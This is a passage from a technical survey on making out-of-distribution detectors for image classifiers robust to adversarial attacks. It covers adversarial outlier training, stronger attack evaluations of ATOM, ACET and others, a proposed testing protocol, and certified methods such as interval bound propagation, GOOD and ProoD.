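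| OOD images | Classifier's training | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 24.7% | 7.3% | 31.1% |
| Ordinary | Adversarial | 72.8% | 46.0% | 68.6% |
| Attacked | Ordinary | 100% | 88.7% | 100% |
| Attacked | Adversarial | 49.2% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

Adversarial training more than doubled the share of ordinary OOD images that each detector accepted as familiar. Song and colleagues plotted the network's features and found that familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped much more after the training. A network that learns to ignore small changes may also lose some of the fine detail that distinguishes unfamiliar images.

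The training helps less under attack than it appears to. With ODIN, the adversarially trained network accepted 49.2% of the attacked images but 72.8% of the originals, so an attacker who only wanted images accepted would have done better to submit them unchanged. The attack was also designed to produce a particular label, which presumably made acceptance less likely.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) made a much larger comparison, testing 21 detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet by different methods. Some were trained on familiar images perturbed by PGD. The table gives results for four ℓ2 budgets, where a budget of 0 means no perturbation.

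| ℓ2 budget in training | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.9% | 70.5% | 62.9% | 56.2% |
| Average AUROC | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Average FPR95 | 42% | 52% | 66% | 71% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 3 spread evenly over a whole ImageNet picture changes each value by only about 2/255. So fairly small perturbations of familiar images can noticeably lower AUROC, although a budget of 0.05 left it unchanged. The drop was largest for scores based on confidence and smaller for some based on distances between features.

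None of these 56 networks was trained on outliers, so the comparison can't show the effect of training on perturbed outliers. Other evidence is mixed. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with ALOE, perturbing the outliers recovered most of the small loss caused by perturbing familiar images. In Augustin and colleagues' experiments, ACET did slightly worse than outlier exposure on ordinary images, though with a smaller network. When Botschen and colleagues perturbed familiar images to raise their energy, as well as perturbing outliers, performance became significantly worse, so they dropped the idea.

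The choice of detector matters too. Krumpl and colleagues found that which training method was paired with which detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did alone. The results for adversarial outlier exposure cover one network and two scores, and the gain on CIFAR-100 was about twice as large with energy as with confidence.

### Do these detectors answer the wrong question?

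Li and colleagues argue that better training can't fix the basic problem, which is that a classifier learns only what it needs to tell its own classes apart. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to learn how dogs differ from cats, so their features almost entirely overlapped, and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of just 0.537.

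Confidence has a different flaw, which is that it measures doubt about the label. An ImageNet photograph that shows objects from several classes is familiar, but the right label is unclear. When Li and colleagues compared such photographs with OOD images, scores based on logits separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

An extra output for "unknown" helps if the training outliers resemble the unfamiliar inputs the network later receives. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "unknown". It then flagged bottles and cans as unknown but often missed hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups. Perturbed outliers are unlikely to solve this, since a cup with slightly altered pixels is still a cup and gives the network little information about hamsters.

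They also complain that outlier exposure can make the classifier worse at its main job. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without outliers, then tested both versions on pictures of the same classes from other datasets and on CIFAR-10 pictures with added noise, blur, fog and similar corruptions. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy on these images by more than 10%. This loss matters because a self-driving car that encounters a stop sign half covered in snow needs the correct label more than a warning that the picture is unusual.

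Some of that loss may be due to the choice of outliers. The outliers and many of the test pictures from other datasets came from ImageNet, so the network may have learned to be unsure about anything from that source. But this can't explain the loss on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures. Adversarial outlier exposure lowered accuracy only slightly, but Botschen and colleagues measured accuracy only on ordinary test images, so this result doesn't answer the objection.

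The best reply to the first complaint is that training with outliers can, in principle, teach a model to estimate the right quantity. Bitterwolf and colleagues showed that an ideally trained extra output gives the probability that an input came from the outlier collection. This is close to what Li and colleagues say detectors should estimate, the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. They accept that an extra class can work with representative outliers, but consider such outliers unrealistic in many applications. So the disagreement is largely about how well the training outliers can cover the inputs a detector will receive. Partial coverage can still help, as it did in most of Li and colleagues' own tests of outlier exposure.

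Some scores also measure more than doubt about the label. Krumpl and colleagues compared OOD images first with familiar images that the classifier had labelled correctly, then with ones it had mislabelled. The AUROC for plain confidence fell from 0.907 to 0.677. For GRAM, a score that checks how features vary together in many layers of the network, the AUROC was 0.897 in both comparisons, so GRAM evidently responds to something other than whether the classifier is right.

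This reply has limits. Li and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on real examples of both familiar and OOD features, which no practical detector could do, and it still made errors. Even with features from a very large model trained on internet-scale data, its AUROC on a hard test was more than 5 points below perfect. They used only the features just before the output, so earlier layers may hold information that their test missed. The reply also does not offset the lost accuracy on shifted images, although Krumpl and colleagues mention recent training methods that aim to improve both detection and accuracy under shift.

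### Adversarial images for tuning a detector

Adversarial images have another possible use that leaves the classifier unchanged. Many detectors have settings that engineers tune on a sample of OOD images, which they may not have. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, tested three substitutes:

- images of Gaussian noise
- familiar images perturbed by one FGSM step that raises the classification loss
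- classes held out from the familiar data, with the network retrained without them

They tuned each detector to separate familiar images from the substitute, then tested it on real OOD sets. The table shows the average AUROC across those sets for some of the combinations. ASH removes small feature values, KNN uses the distance to nearby training images, and VRA and PLF reshape the features in more flexible ways.

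| Familiar data | Detector (number of settings) | Gaussian noise | Adversarial images | Held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ASH (1) | 0.779 | 0.810 | 0.798 |
| CIFAR-10 | VRA (3) | 0.745 | 0.890 | 0.898 |
| CIFAR-100 | PLF (7) | 0.676 | 0.801 | 0.809 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | PLF (7) | 0.815 | 0.803 | 0.871 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | KNN (1) | 0.714 | 0.826 | 0.826 |

Adversarial images usually worked better than noise on the CIFAR datasets, sometimes by a wide margin. On ImageNet, the results depended on the detector and the network. For the ASH detector, adversarial images were the best substitute on all five test sets with 200 classes, but noise was the best on all five with 1,000 classes and a smaller network, MobileNet.

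Tuning on held-out classes worked best for VRA and PLF, the detectors with more settings. With CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, it gave the highest AUROC in 10 of 12 tests for each detector. Mondal and colleagues suggest that a flexible detector can overfit to noise or to adversarial perturbations. Also, by Chen and colleagues' reasoning, a perturbed picture of a cat is still a familiar input, so a detector tuned to flag it may learn to spot the perturbation instead of unfamiliar content.

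However, adversarial images take much less compute, because they need only one gradient step on the existing network, while the held-out method required training 50 extra networks for CIFAR-10 alone. Tuning on real OOD images can still improve detection. On CIFAR-10, PLF reached an AUROC of 0.897 on similar-looking OOD sets when tuned on real OOD images, and 0.868 when tuned on held-out classes.

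## Testing the trained detector against stronger attacks

A detector gives each ordinary test picture one score. An attack can alter the picture in any way within the perturbation budget, so testers need the highest score among all the altered versions. They can't try every version, so they run a search and report the highest score it finds. A weak search can miss higher scores and make the detector look more robust than it is. Some early robustness results for perturbed-outlier training depended on weak searches.

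### How a search can stall

Training on perturbed outliers makes the search harder, because it flattens the score around each outlier. Suppose an attacker can change an outlier in only one direction, by up to 1 unit either way, and a ten-class model gives these confidences:

```
0.95 |                                    *****
0.50 |                                   *
0.30 |****
0.20 |    ********
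0.10 |            ***********************
     +-----------------------------------------
      -1                  0             0.7   1
```

The original outlier is at 0, where confidence is 0.10, the lowest possible. Confidence stays at exactly 0.10 over a wide stretch on both sides. Further left it rises slowly to 0.30, and on the right it jumps to 0.95 between 0.7 and 0.8.

If PGD starts at the outlier, the gradient is zero, so the search never moves and reports 0.10 whether it runs for ten steps or a thousand. A search from −0.8 finds a slope but follows it to the wrong end and reports 0.30. Only a start to the right of 0.7 leads to 0.95. A random start lands there 15% of the time, so five random starts have a 56% chance of finding the confident region, and twenty have a 96% chance. A real image has thousands of pixel values, and the confident region may fill much less than 15% of the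 budget.

A small gradient doesn't by itself stall the search, because PGD uses only the gradient's sign. The search stalls when the gradient is exactly zero, for example because every unit in some layer is off, or so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Meinke and colleagues consider this a bigger problem for attacks on detectors than for attacks on classifiers.

Testing with the same search used in training is especially risky. Training rewards the model for making that search fail, and the model can do so by removing the gradient that leads to a region where it is confident while leaving the region in place.

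### Re-testing ATOM and ACET

Meinke and colleagues combined three searches, each of which maximised the score the detector uses. They altered only the OOD images, with a budget of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.5/255.

- The first was APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It ran for 500 steps from each of five random starts.
- The second was a 200-step PGD with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. The step size began at 0.1, ten times the budget. It halved whenever a step failed to raise the confidence and grew by 10% otherwise.
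- The third, Square Attack, needs no gradients. It changes randomly placed squares of the image and keeps the changes that raise the score. Each image got 5,000 tries.

The second search used seven starting points. Three were random points within the budget, and three were the original image with a tiny amount of noise added to move it off an exactly flat spot. The seventh was a lower-contrast version of the image, with every pixel value moved as far towards mid-grey as the budget allowed. This put nearly every pixel value at the edge of the budget, as far as possible from the flat centre.

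For each image, Meinke and colleagues kept the highest confidence that any search had found. Suppose one search reaches a confidence of 0.95 on an image of a mailbox but only 0.20 on an image of a bench, while another reaches 0.30 on the mailbox and 0.90 on the bench. They would keep 0.95 and 0.90, which counts the detector as fooled on both images even though each search fooled it on only one. The adversarial AUROC is computed from these highest values. It is an upper bound on the true worst-case AUROC, because a better attack could only lower it.

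They first trained new copies of ATOM and ACET with a ResNet-18, photographs from OpenImages as outliers and a training budget of 0.01. These are the AUROC figures with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data:

| OOD images | ATOM, no attack | ATOM, attacked | ACET, no attack | ACET, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.944 | 0.241 | 0.993 | 0.046 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.783 | 0.217 | 0.860 | 0.040 |
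| Classrooms (LSUN) | 0.798 | 0.201 | 0.892 | 0.037 |
| Smooth noise | 0.995 | 0.732 | 0.999 | 0.402 |

On all three sets of photographs, ATOM and ACET both ranked attacked OOD images as more familiar than most real CIFAR-10 images. ACET did little better than outlier exposure, which has no defence against attacks and scored between 0 and 0.03 on the same sets. When the attack budget rose to 8/255, about three times the budget used in training, AUROC on house numbers fell to 0.015 for ATOM and 0.011 for ACET.

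ATOM did much better with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data. Its adversarial AUROC was 0.670 on house numbers, 0.756 on classrooms and 0.503 on CIFAR-10, while ACET stayed below 0.03 on all three. But this ATOM model's accuracy was only 68.3%, about nine points below the plain model's. Meinke and colleagues also think a more sophisticated attack could well lower ATOM's figures.

Under the same attack, this version of ATOM had an FPR95 of 97.4% on house numbers, so a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images would have stopped almost none of the attacked ones. Its AUROC was still 0.670. To see how both figures can hold, suppose every attacked image reaches a confidence of 0.60 and 67% of familiar images score higher. AUROC is then 0.67, but the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images has to be below 0.60, so the detector accepts every attacked image.

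### The published models

Retraining can go wrong, so Meinke and colleagues also attacked the models that Chen and colleagues had released with the ATOM paper. These DenseNets were trained on the older web collection with a budget of 8/255, and the attack again used a budget of only 0.01. The figures are AUROC on house numbers.

| Model and familiar data | No attack | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| ATOM, CIFAR-10 | 0.996 | 0.086 |
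| ACET, CIFAR-10 | 0.953 | 0.876 |
| ATOM, CIFAR-100 | 0.936 | 0.002 |
| ACET, CIFAR-100 | 0.902 | 0.000 |

Three of the four models had almost no robustness. The exception is ACET on CIFAR-10, which also scored 0.805 against CIFAR-100 and 0.950 against classrooms. Meinke and colleagues write that the released models do even worse than the copies they retrained themselves, but this one doesn't. Its larger training budget may explain the difference, or the retrained copy may have been a failed run, which is common with this method. The released model is less accurate than an ordinary one, at 91.5% on CIFAR-10 compared with 95.0%.

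The gap between ATOM's results in the original test and the new one is too large for different test sets to explain. Chen and colleagues reported an average FPR95 of 20.6% under attack on CIFAR-10, meaning that 79.4% of the attacked OOD images scored below a threshold that 95% of familiar images passed. AUROC must therefore have averaged at least 0.794 × 0.95, or 0.75. With a third of the budget, the new attack lowered AUROC to between 0.086 and 0.400 on four OOD sets.

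The new attack also reversed the ranking of ACET and ATOM. In the original test, ACET looked far less robust than ATOM, with an FPR95 of 74.5%. A weak attack can therefore distort the ranking of models as well as exaggerate their robustness, because it can favour those whose confident regions are hardest to find.

Robustness also varied enormously from one OOD set to another. For the retrained CIFAR-10 models, the adversarial AUROC was:

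| OOD images | ATOM | ACET |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| iSUN (scenes) | 0.988 | 0.921 |
| Resized LSUN (scenes) | 0.984 | 0.913 |
| Textures | 0.747 | 0.416 |
| New images from the training outliers' source | 0.223 | 0.056 |

A paper that tested only on the first three sets could have reported near-perfect robustness. The last row is the most surprising, because the models had trained on perturbed versions of similar pictures. A small attack may be unable to hide the artefacts in shrunken photographs such as resized LSUN. The high scores on noise are even weaker evidence of robustness, because outlier exposure reached 0.982 on noise without any defence, and Meinke and colleagues say a more powerful attack might lower all the noise scores.

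There is some evidence that their attack was strong on the main test sets. They proved a lower limit on AUROC for their own detector, ProoD, and the attack came within 1.4 percentage points of that limit on each set. ATOM and ACET have no such limit, so the true robustness of these two detectors could be lower than the attack showed.

### Attacking familiar inputs, OOD inputs or both

Meinke and colleagues left familiar images alone. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested attacks on familiar images, on OOD images and on both.

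Attacking both familiar and OOD images can hurt the detector much more than attacking either group alone. Suppose a familiar image scores 0.70, an OOD image scores 0.40, and an attack can move any score by 0.20. Attacking only the familiar image leaves the scores at 0.50 and 0.40, and attacking only the OOD image leaves them at 0.70 and 0.60. In both cases the familiar image still scores higher, as it should. Attacking both images gives 0.50 and 0.60, so the OOD image wrongly scores higher.

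They used a budget of 8/255 and retrained the earlier defences with the same budget where possible. The table gives AUROC averaged over eight OOD sets, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. The first three detectors use the classifier's confidence as their score.

| Detector | No attack | Familiar attacked | OOD attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed familiar images, no outliers | 0.735 | 0.462 | 0.442 | 0.174 |
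| Perturbed familiar images, ordinary outliers | 0.780 | 0.544 | 0.527 | 0.285 |
| ALOE (both perturbed) | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| ATOM | 0.983 | 0.156 | 0.447 | 0.067 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

When both groups were attacked, every earlier defence did worse than chance. The best, which scored 0.415, was trained on perturbed familiar images alone, using a more refined method than the one in the table. ALOE's paper had reported 0.913 for an attack on both groups at a smaller budget of 1/255. At the larger budget, training on perturbed outliers as well as perturbed familiar images barely changed the scores in the last column.

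ATOM's weakness in the second column is expected, because it trains only on perturbed outliers. That column doesn't matter to someone whose only concern is the detector accepting unfamiliar inputs. But averaging over both kinds of attack would hide the difference between ATOM and ALOE.

These attacks were weaker than those of Meinke and colleagues. Each started from one random point. PGD ran for 100 steps against ATD and ATOM but only ten against the other methods, so the true figures for those other methods may be even lower. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.728 for ATOM when they attacked only the OOD images. Meinke and colleagues reduced the AUROC of the released CIFAR-100 ATOM model to between 0.002 and 0.150 with a third of the budget. The OOD sets differed, and the two copies of ATOM may have too, but a larger budget should make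 a detector look worse. The most likely explanation is that PGD from a single start often stalled.

### Attacking the wrong score

Open-set adversarial defence (OSAD) adds layers that remove noise from the features, and trains the network to reconstruct the original image from an attacked one. Its developers tested it only against attacks that change the classifier's label. Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked the label and the detector separately, altering only familiar CIFAR-10 images:

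| | Label attacked | Detector attacked |
|---|---|---|
| OSAD, classification accuracy | 41.9% | 77.7% |
| OSAD, detection AUROC | 0.813 | 0.544 |
| ATD, classification accuracy | 62.2% | 84.7% |
| ATD, detection AUROC | 0.918 | 0.837 |

Each attack mainly reduced performance on its own target. An attacker can reduce OSAD's detection of unfamiliar inputs almost to chance, although OSAD appears to detect them fairly well under attack if one looks only at the first column. If the attacker alters the OOD images too, AUROC drops to 0.251.

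Karunanayake and colleagues use "robust OOD detection" to mean resisting attacks on the detector, and "unified robustness" to mean handling both attacks on the classifier and ordinary OOD inputs. A method can achieve unified robustness without robust OOD detection.

*TriScore* is a recent example. In its main experiments, which use attacks on the classifier, it has the best average AUROC of the detectors compared on four large networks. But the combined attack on label and detector that defeated it on Swin-T also worked on the other three networks. With a budget of 4/255, the share of images both misclassified and undetected rose from 33% to 87% on the vision transformer ViT-B/16, and from 45% to 97% on the convolutional network RegNet. The paper states that TriScore is not robust to this attack.

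Part of TriScore's formula is awkward to differentiate because it divides by the size of a gradient. The attack recomputes that part at every step but treats it as a constant when calculating the direction of the next step. Without an approximation like this, a tester might have found the detector hard to attack and mistaken that for robustness.

An attack can also fail if it targets only one part of the score. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) proposes ROSS, which needs no retraining. ROSS adds random noise to 25 copies of an input, scores each copy with an existing detector and takes the median. High-confidence inputs get a bonus, which is larger when their 25 scores vary less. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 after a 40-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255. PRO and ROSS both build on fDBD, a score that estimates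 the distance to the classifier's decision boundaries.

| Detector | AUROC, familiar attacked | AUROC, OOD attacked | FPR95, OOD attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.279 | 0.038 | 99.99% |
| Energy | 0.208 | 0.032 | 99.99% |
| fDBD | 0.355 | 0.179 | 99.6% |
| PRO | 0.541 | 0.196 | 99.5% |
| ROSS | 0.591 | 0.588 | 82.0% |

PRO helps a good deal against attacks meant to get familiar images rejected, but hardly at all against attacks meant to get OOD images accepted, so testing only one kind of attack could have been very misleading. ROSS is about equally robust to both kinds, but it still accepts 82% of the attacked OOD images.

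The attack on ROSS followed the gradient of the underlying fDBD score rather than ROSS's final score. Stoica and colleagues also tried attacking the final score, averaging gradients over several draws of the random noise. With a budget of 4/255 and five noisy copies, AUROC was about 3 points higher than under the simpler attack. They conclude that the simpler attack is the right one to report. But an attacker who knows the whole detector can also use the simpler attack, so a tailored attack that does worse hasn't found the worst case and gives little assurance that the simpler one has. Attacks without gradients also failed to lower the score reliably within the budget, which is better evidence for ROSS.

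The noise also worsens detection when there is no attack. In a version of ROSS built on an entropy-based score, noise with a standard deviation of 0.025 gave an AUROC of 0.912 without an attack and 0.189 with OOD images attacked at 8/255. Raising the noise to 0.1 changed these figures to 0.847 and 0.543. At 0.25, the AUROC without an attack fell to 0.588, and robustness got slightly worse.

### Detectors built on large models

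Larger models detect ordinary OOD images very well, but their scores are no harder to attack. In tests by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis score had the highest AUROC on ordinary images of any detector they tried, at 0.995. Ten steps of PGD on both familiar and OOD images reduced the AUROC to 0.000.

In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, Fort (2022) attacked a detector built on CLIP, which compares each picture with a list of class names and needs no training on the familiar data. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, an attack with a budget of 1/255 reduced the detector's AUROC from 0.947 to below 0.10. CLIP was the least robust method in the study, less robust even than plain confidence. The attack covered only 128 images, and newer detectors use CLIP differently, so the exact figure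 may not apply to them.

Most tests on text have measured something different. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) detects machine-written text by treating it as the familiar data and human writing as OOD. The test used RAID, a benchmark of texts altered by paraphrasing, synonym swaps, sentence reordering and similar edits. An energy-based version of the detector reached an area under the precision–recall curve of 99.7%. Binoculars, an existing detector that needs no training, had an AUROC of 0.724 and an FPR95 of 64.3%.

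RAID's edits are fixed in advance, so they resemble the blur and weather effects used to test image detectors. The result shows that the detector copes with common ways of disguising machine-written text, but not how it would perform if someone rewrote a text repeatedly, checked the detector's score each time and kept the most successful version.

### A test protocol

These results suggest a procedure for testing a new detector:

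1. State what the attacker may change. Give the budget with its pixel scale, and report results separately for attacks on familiar inputs, on OOD inputs and on both.
2. Attack the final score, including any noise, smoothing or other processing that comes before it. If part of the score has no usable gradient, replace that part with an approximation when calculating the direction of each step. If the score is random, average the gradient over several draws.
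3. Run several searches with different step sizes from different starting points, including some at the edge of the budget, and keep the highest score found for each image. This takes a lot of computing time. Meinke and colleagues limited it to 1,000 images per OOD set for the CIFAR models, and a smaller sample with a strong attack is more informative than a full test set with a weak one.
4. Add a search that needs no gradients, and try images that fooled other detectors. Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked seven other detectors and gave the resulting images to ATD, whose AUROC never fell below 0.865. Direct attacks brought it down to 0.693. If the borrowed images had done more damage than the direct attack, the gradients would have been misleading the search.
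5. Increase the number of steps and restarts until the result stops changing, then increase the budget. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and a budget of 1, an attacker can turn any picture into any other, including the most confidently recognised familiar image. AUROC should therefore fall to about 0. If it levels off well above that, the attack is failing.
6. Use OOD sets that played no part in training or in choosing the model. Include some that closely resemble the familiar data and some from the same source as the training outliers, and give the result for each set as well as the average. Repeat the training too, since two runs of the same method can differ greatly in robustness.
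7. Report FPR95 as well as AUROC, both with and without the attack, along with classification accuracy. Under attack, FPR95 is often close to 100% for every method, and AUROC alone would hide this.

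## Proving an upper limit on the model's confidence

An attack can find a high-confidence picture within the budget, but if it fails, a better attack might still succeed. A certificate is a calculated limit that the model's confidence cannot exceed for any picture within the budget. If the certificate is 0.28 and the best attack reaches 0.20, the maximum confidence lies between 0.20 and 0.28. A certificate of 1.00 would be correct but useless, because confidence can never exceed 1.00.

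Guaranteed AUROC is computed by replacing each OOD image's score with its certified upper limit. Suppose an OOD image has a limit of 0.92 and five familiar images score 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80. No attack within the budget can raise the OOD image's score above the first three, so at least three of the five pairs stay in the right order. The worst-case AUROC lies between the guaranteed AUROC and the adversarial AUROC. A detector without a useful certificate has a guaranteed AUROC of 0, although it may still resist attacks.

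### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) starts with the range of values that each pixel can take and works out, layer by layer, a range for every value the network computes. To get the largest possible value of a weighted sum, it multiplies each positive weight by the top of its input's range and each negative weight by the bottom. For the smallest value, it does the opposite. A ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so applying it to both ends of a range gives the range of its output.

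For example, a small network with two inputs might estimate whether a picture is familiar. It has two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and one output, g = 1.4 − 4h₁ − 4h₂. The probability that the picture is familiar is 1/(1 + e^(−g)). The picture is (0.5, 0.4) and the budget is 0.1.

| Quantity | Original picture | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
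| x₂ | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| h₁ | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| h₂ | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| g | −2.6 | −4.2 | −1.4 |

Both output weights are negative, so the upper limit on g uses the lower limits on h₁ and h₂: 1.4 − 4 · 0.7 − 4 · 0 = −1.4. The network gives the original picture a probability of 0.07, and no change within the budget can raise it above 0.20.

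The true maximum of g is lower still, at −1.8, which gives a probability of 0.14. The first hidden unit reaches 0.7 only at (0.4, 0.3), where the second is 0.1 rather than 0. IBP overestimates because it treats the hidden units as if they could all take their most favourable values at once. It never underestimates the maximum, but its error builds up from layer to layer, and in a deep network the limits are often too loose to be useful.

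### GOOD: training on the limit

*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) introduces *GOOD*, short for guaranteed out-of-distribution detection, which makes the limits useful by training the network to lower them. GOOD calculates a limit that covers all possible perturbations and trains on that, whereas ACET searches for a perturbed outlier and trains on it. (GOOD is unrelated to the 2025 image-generation method of the same name.)

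A classifier's confidence depends on the gaps between its logits, so GOOD uses IBP to find an upper limit D_kl on each gap z_k − z_l. The confidence then cannot exceed

max over classes k of 1 / Σ_l exp(−D_kl),

where D_kk is 0. With ten classes, if no logit can exceed another by more than 0.5, the confidence is at most 1/(1 + 9e^(−0.5)), or about 0.155.

The outlier loss is log(D²/2 + 1), where D is the largest of these limits. D can be enormous early in training, and the logarithm keeps the outlier loss from swamping the classification loss. At D = 1,000, for example, the outlier loss is about 13. Even so, Bitterwolf and colleagues had to raise both the budget and the weight of the outlier loss gradually, because training could otherwise collapse, as it sometimes did with ACET.

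Because some of the outliers were photographs of CIFAR-10 classes, one version, GOOD₈₀, applies the certified loss only to the 80% of outliers in each batch with the lowest limits. For the rest it uses the same loss with a budget of zero. GOOD₁₀₀ applies the certified loss to all of them. These are the results for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Training | Accuracy | CIFAR-100, AUROC | CIFAR-100, guaranteed | House numbers, AUROC | House numbers, guaranteed |
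|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90.1% | 0.843 | 0 | 0.877 | 0 |
| Outlier exposure | 90.7% | 0.924 | 0 | 0.976 | 0 |
| GOOD₈₀ | 90.1% | 0.856 | 0.423 | 0.940 | 0.380 |
| GOOD₁₀₀ | 90.1% | 0.700 | 0.542 | 0.755 | 0.569 |

The guarantees also held for kinds of images the model had not trained on. For a photograph of a chimpanzee, GOOD₈₀'s confidence was guaranteed to stay below 22.7% for any perturbation within the budget (the minimum possible is 10%). But models with better guarantees were worse at detecting ordinary OOD images, and GOOD₁₀₀ was worse at this than a model trained without outliers.

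GOOD's main drawback is that it rules out networks with the depth and normalization layers of a modern classifier, which limits its accuracy. The table doesn't show this loss because all four of its models use a network without those features. A ResNet-18 reaches about 95% on CIFAR-10. When Meinke and colleagues retrained GOOD with OpenImages photographs as outliers, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only about 87%, and they could not get it above 25% on CIFAR-100.

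GOOD works much better when the outliers look nothing like the familiar data. For house numbers, GOOD₁₀₀ had an accuracy of 96.3% and, with a budget of 0.03, a guaranteed AUROC of 0.973 against CIFAR-100. On handwritten digits, it separated ordinary letters from digits with an AUROC of 0.990, although it was not trained on letters. With a budget of 0.3, the guaranteed AUROC for letters was only 0.033. A change that large may be enough to make some letters look like digits.

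### ProoD: a small certified network beside an ordinary one

ProoD, which Meinke and colleagues published after GOOD, divides the work between two networks. A small discriminator estimates p(in|x), the probability that an input x is familiar, and only this network needs a certificate. An ordinary classifier estimates p(y|x,in), the probability of class y if the input is familiar. If the input is unfamiliar, ProoD gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K. Together this gives

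p(y|x) = p(y|x,in) · p(in|x) + (1 − p(in|x))/K.

The attacker may be able to push p(y|x,in) all the way to 1. Setting it to 1 in the formula gives a limit that no longer depends on the classifier:

highest confidence within the budget ≤ 1/K + (1 − 1/K) · (highest p(in|x) within the budget).

Suppose K = 10 and IBP certifies that p(in|x) is at most 0.2, as it does for the small network above. Even if an attack makes the classifier certain that a mailbox is a truck, the final confidence is at most 0.2 · 1 + 0.8/10, or 0.28.

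Ordinary unfamiliar images rarely need this protection, because outlier exposure trains the classifier to assign them low confidence. The final confidence is then low even if the discriminator wrongly accepts the image. The discriminator matters when an attack has made the classifier confident about an unfamiliar image.

Training has two stages. First, the discriminator learns to minimise

(average over familiar images of log(1 + e^(−g))) + (average over outliers of log(1 + e^ḡ)),

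where g is its output and ḡ is the IBP limit on that output. Familiar images get no such treatment, because ProoD doesn't try to protect them from attack. GOOD needs a limit for every pair of classes, but ProoD needs only one, which makes training more stable and practical with many classes. The discriminator has five layers with weights, and larger versions gave no better guarantees. In the second stage, Meinke and colleagues freeze the discriminator and train the classifier with outlier exposure on the combined prediction.

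Between the stages they add a constant Δ to g. The first stage treats familiar images and worst-case outliers as equally common, so p(in|x) tends to be low even for familiar images. Adding Δ multiplies the odds that an image is familiar by e^Δ. For CIFAR-10 they chose Δ = 3, which amounts to assuming that familiar images are about 20 times as common as outliers. This improves ordinary detection but weakens the guarantee. A certified limit of 0.2 on p(in|x) becomes 0.83, and the limit on confidence rises from 0.28 to 0.85.

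### What ProoD guarantees in practice

The following results use a budget of 0.01. Accuracy with ProoD was 95.0% on CIFAR-10, 77.2% on CIFAR-100 and 97.3% on Restricted ImageNet, which consists of photographs of nine types of animals. Each figure was within 0.2 percentage points of the accuracy with outlier exposure.

| Familiar data | OOD images | Outlier exposure, AUROC | ProoD, AUROC | ProoD, guaranteed |
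|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.911 | 0.898 | 0.461 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.973 | 0.983 | 0.533 |
| CIFAR-10 | Classrooms | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.583 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.774 | 0.766 | 0.173 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.923 | 0.915 | 0.197 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classrooms | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.225 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Flowers | 0.969 | 0.969 | 0.575 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Aircraft | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.674 |
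| Restricted ImageNet | Cars | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.657 |

The guarantee barely reduces accuracy or ordinary detection performance, but it is modest. On CIFAR-100, the guaranteed AUROC is far below the 0.5 of random ranking. Attacks brought ProoD's AUROC almost down to the guarantee on every set in the table, so the low guarantee on CIFAR-100 reflects a poor worst case rather than loose limits. The gap was much wider on uniform noise, where the CIFAR-10 model had a guaranteed AUROC of 0.350 and an attacked AUROC of 0.947, so its true robustness there is unknown.

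Neither the classifier nor the discriminator would do as well alone. The CIFAR-10 discriminator by itself has a higher guaranteed AUROC against CIFAR-100 than the combined model, at 0.571, but its AUROC without an attack is only 0.629. A certified discriminator can also be added to an already trained classifier without changing the predicted labels, because the formula preserves the order of the classes. On Restricted ImageNet against flowers, this gave a guaranteed AUROC of 0.501, compared with 0.575 when the classifier was trained with the discriminator in place.

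### Low confidence far from the data

ProoD also keeps all the weights in the discriminator's output layer negative, which prevents the model from becoming ever more confident as inputs grow without limit, as ordinary ReLU networks do. Each weight is set to −e^s, and training adjusts s, so no update can make the weight positive.

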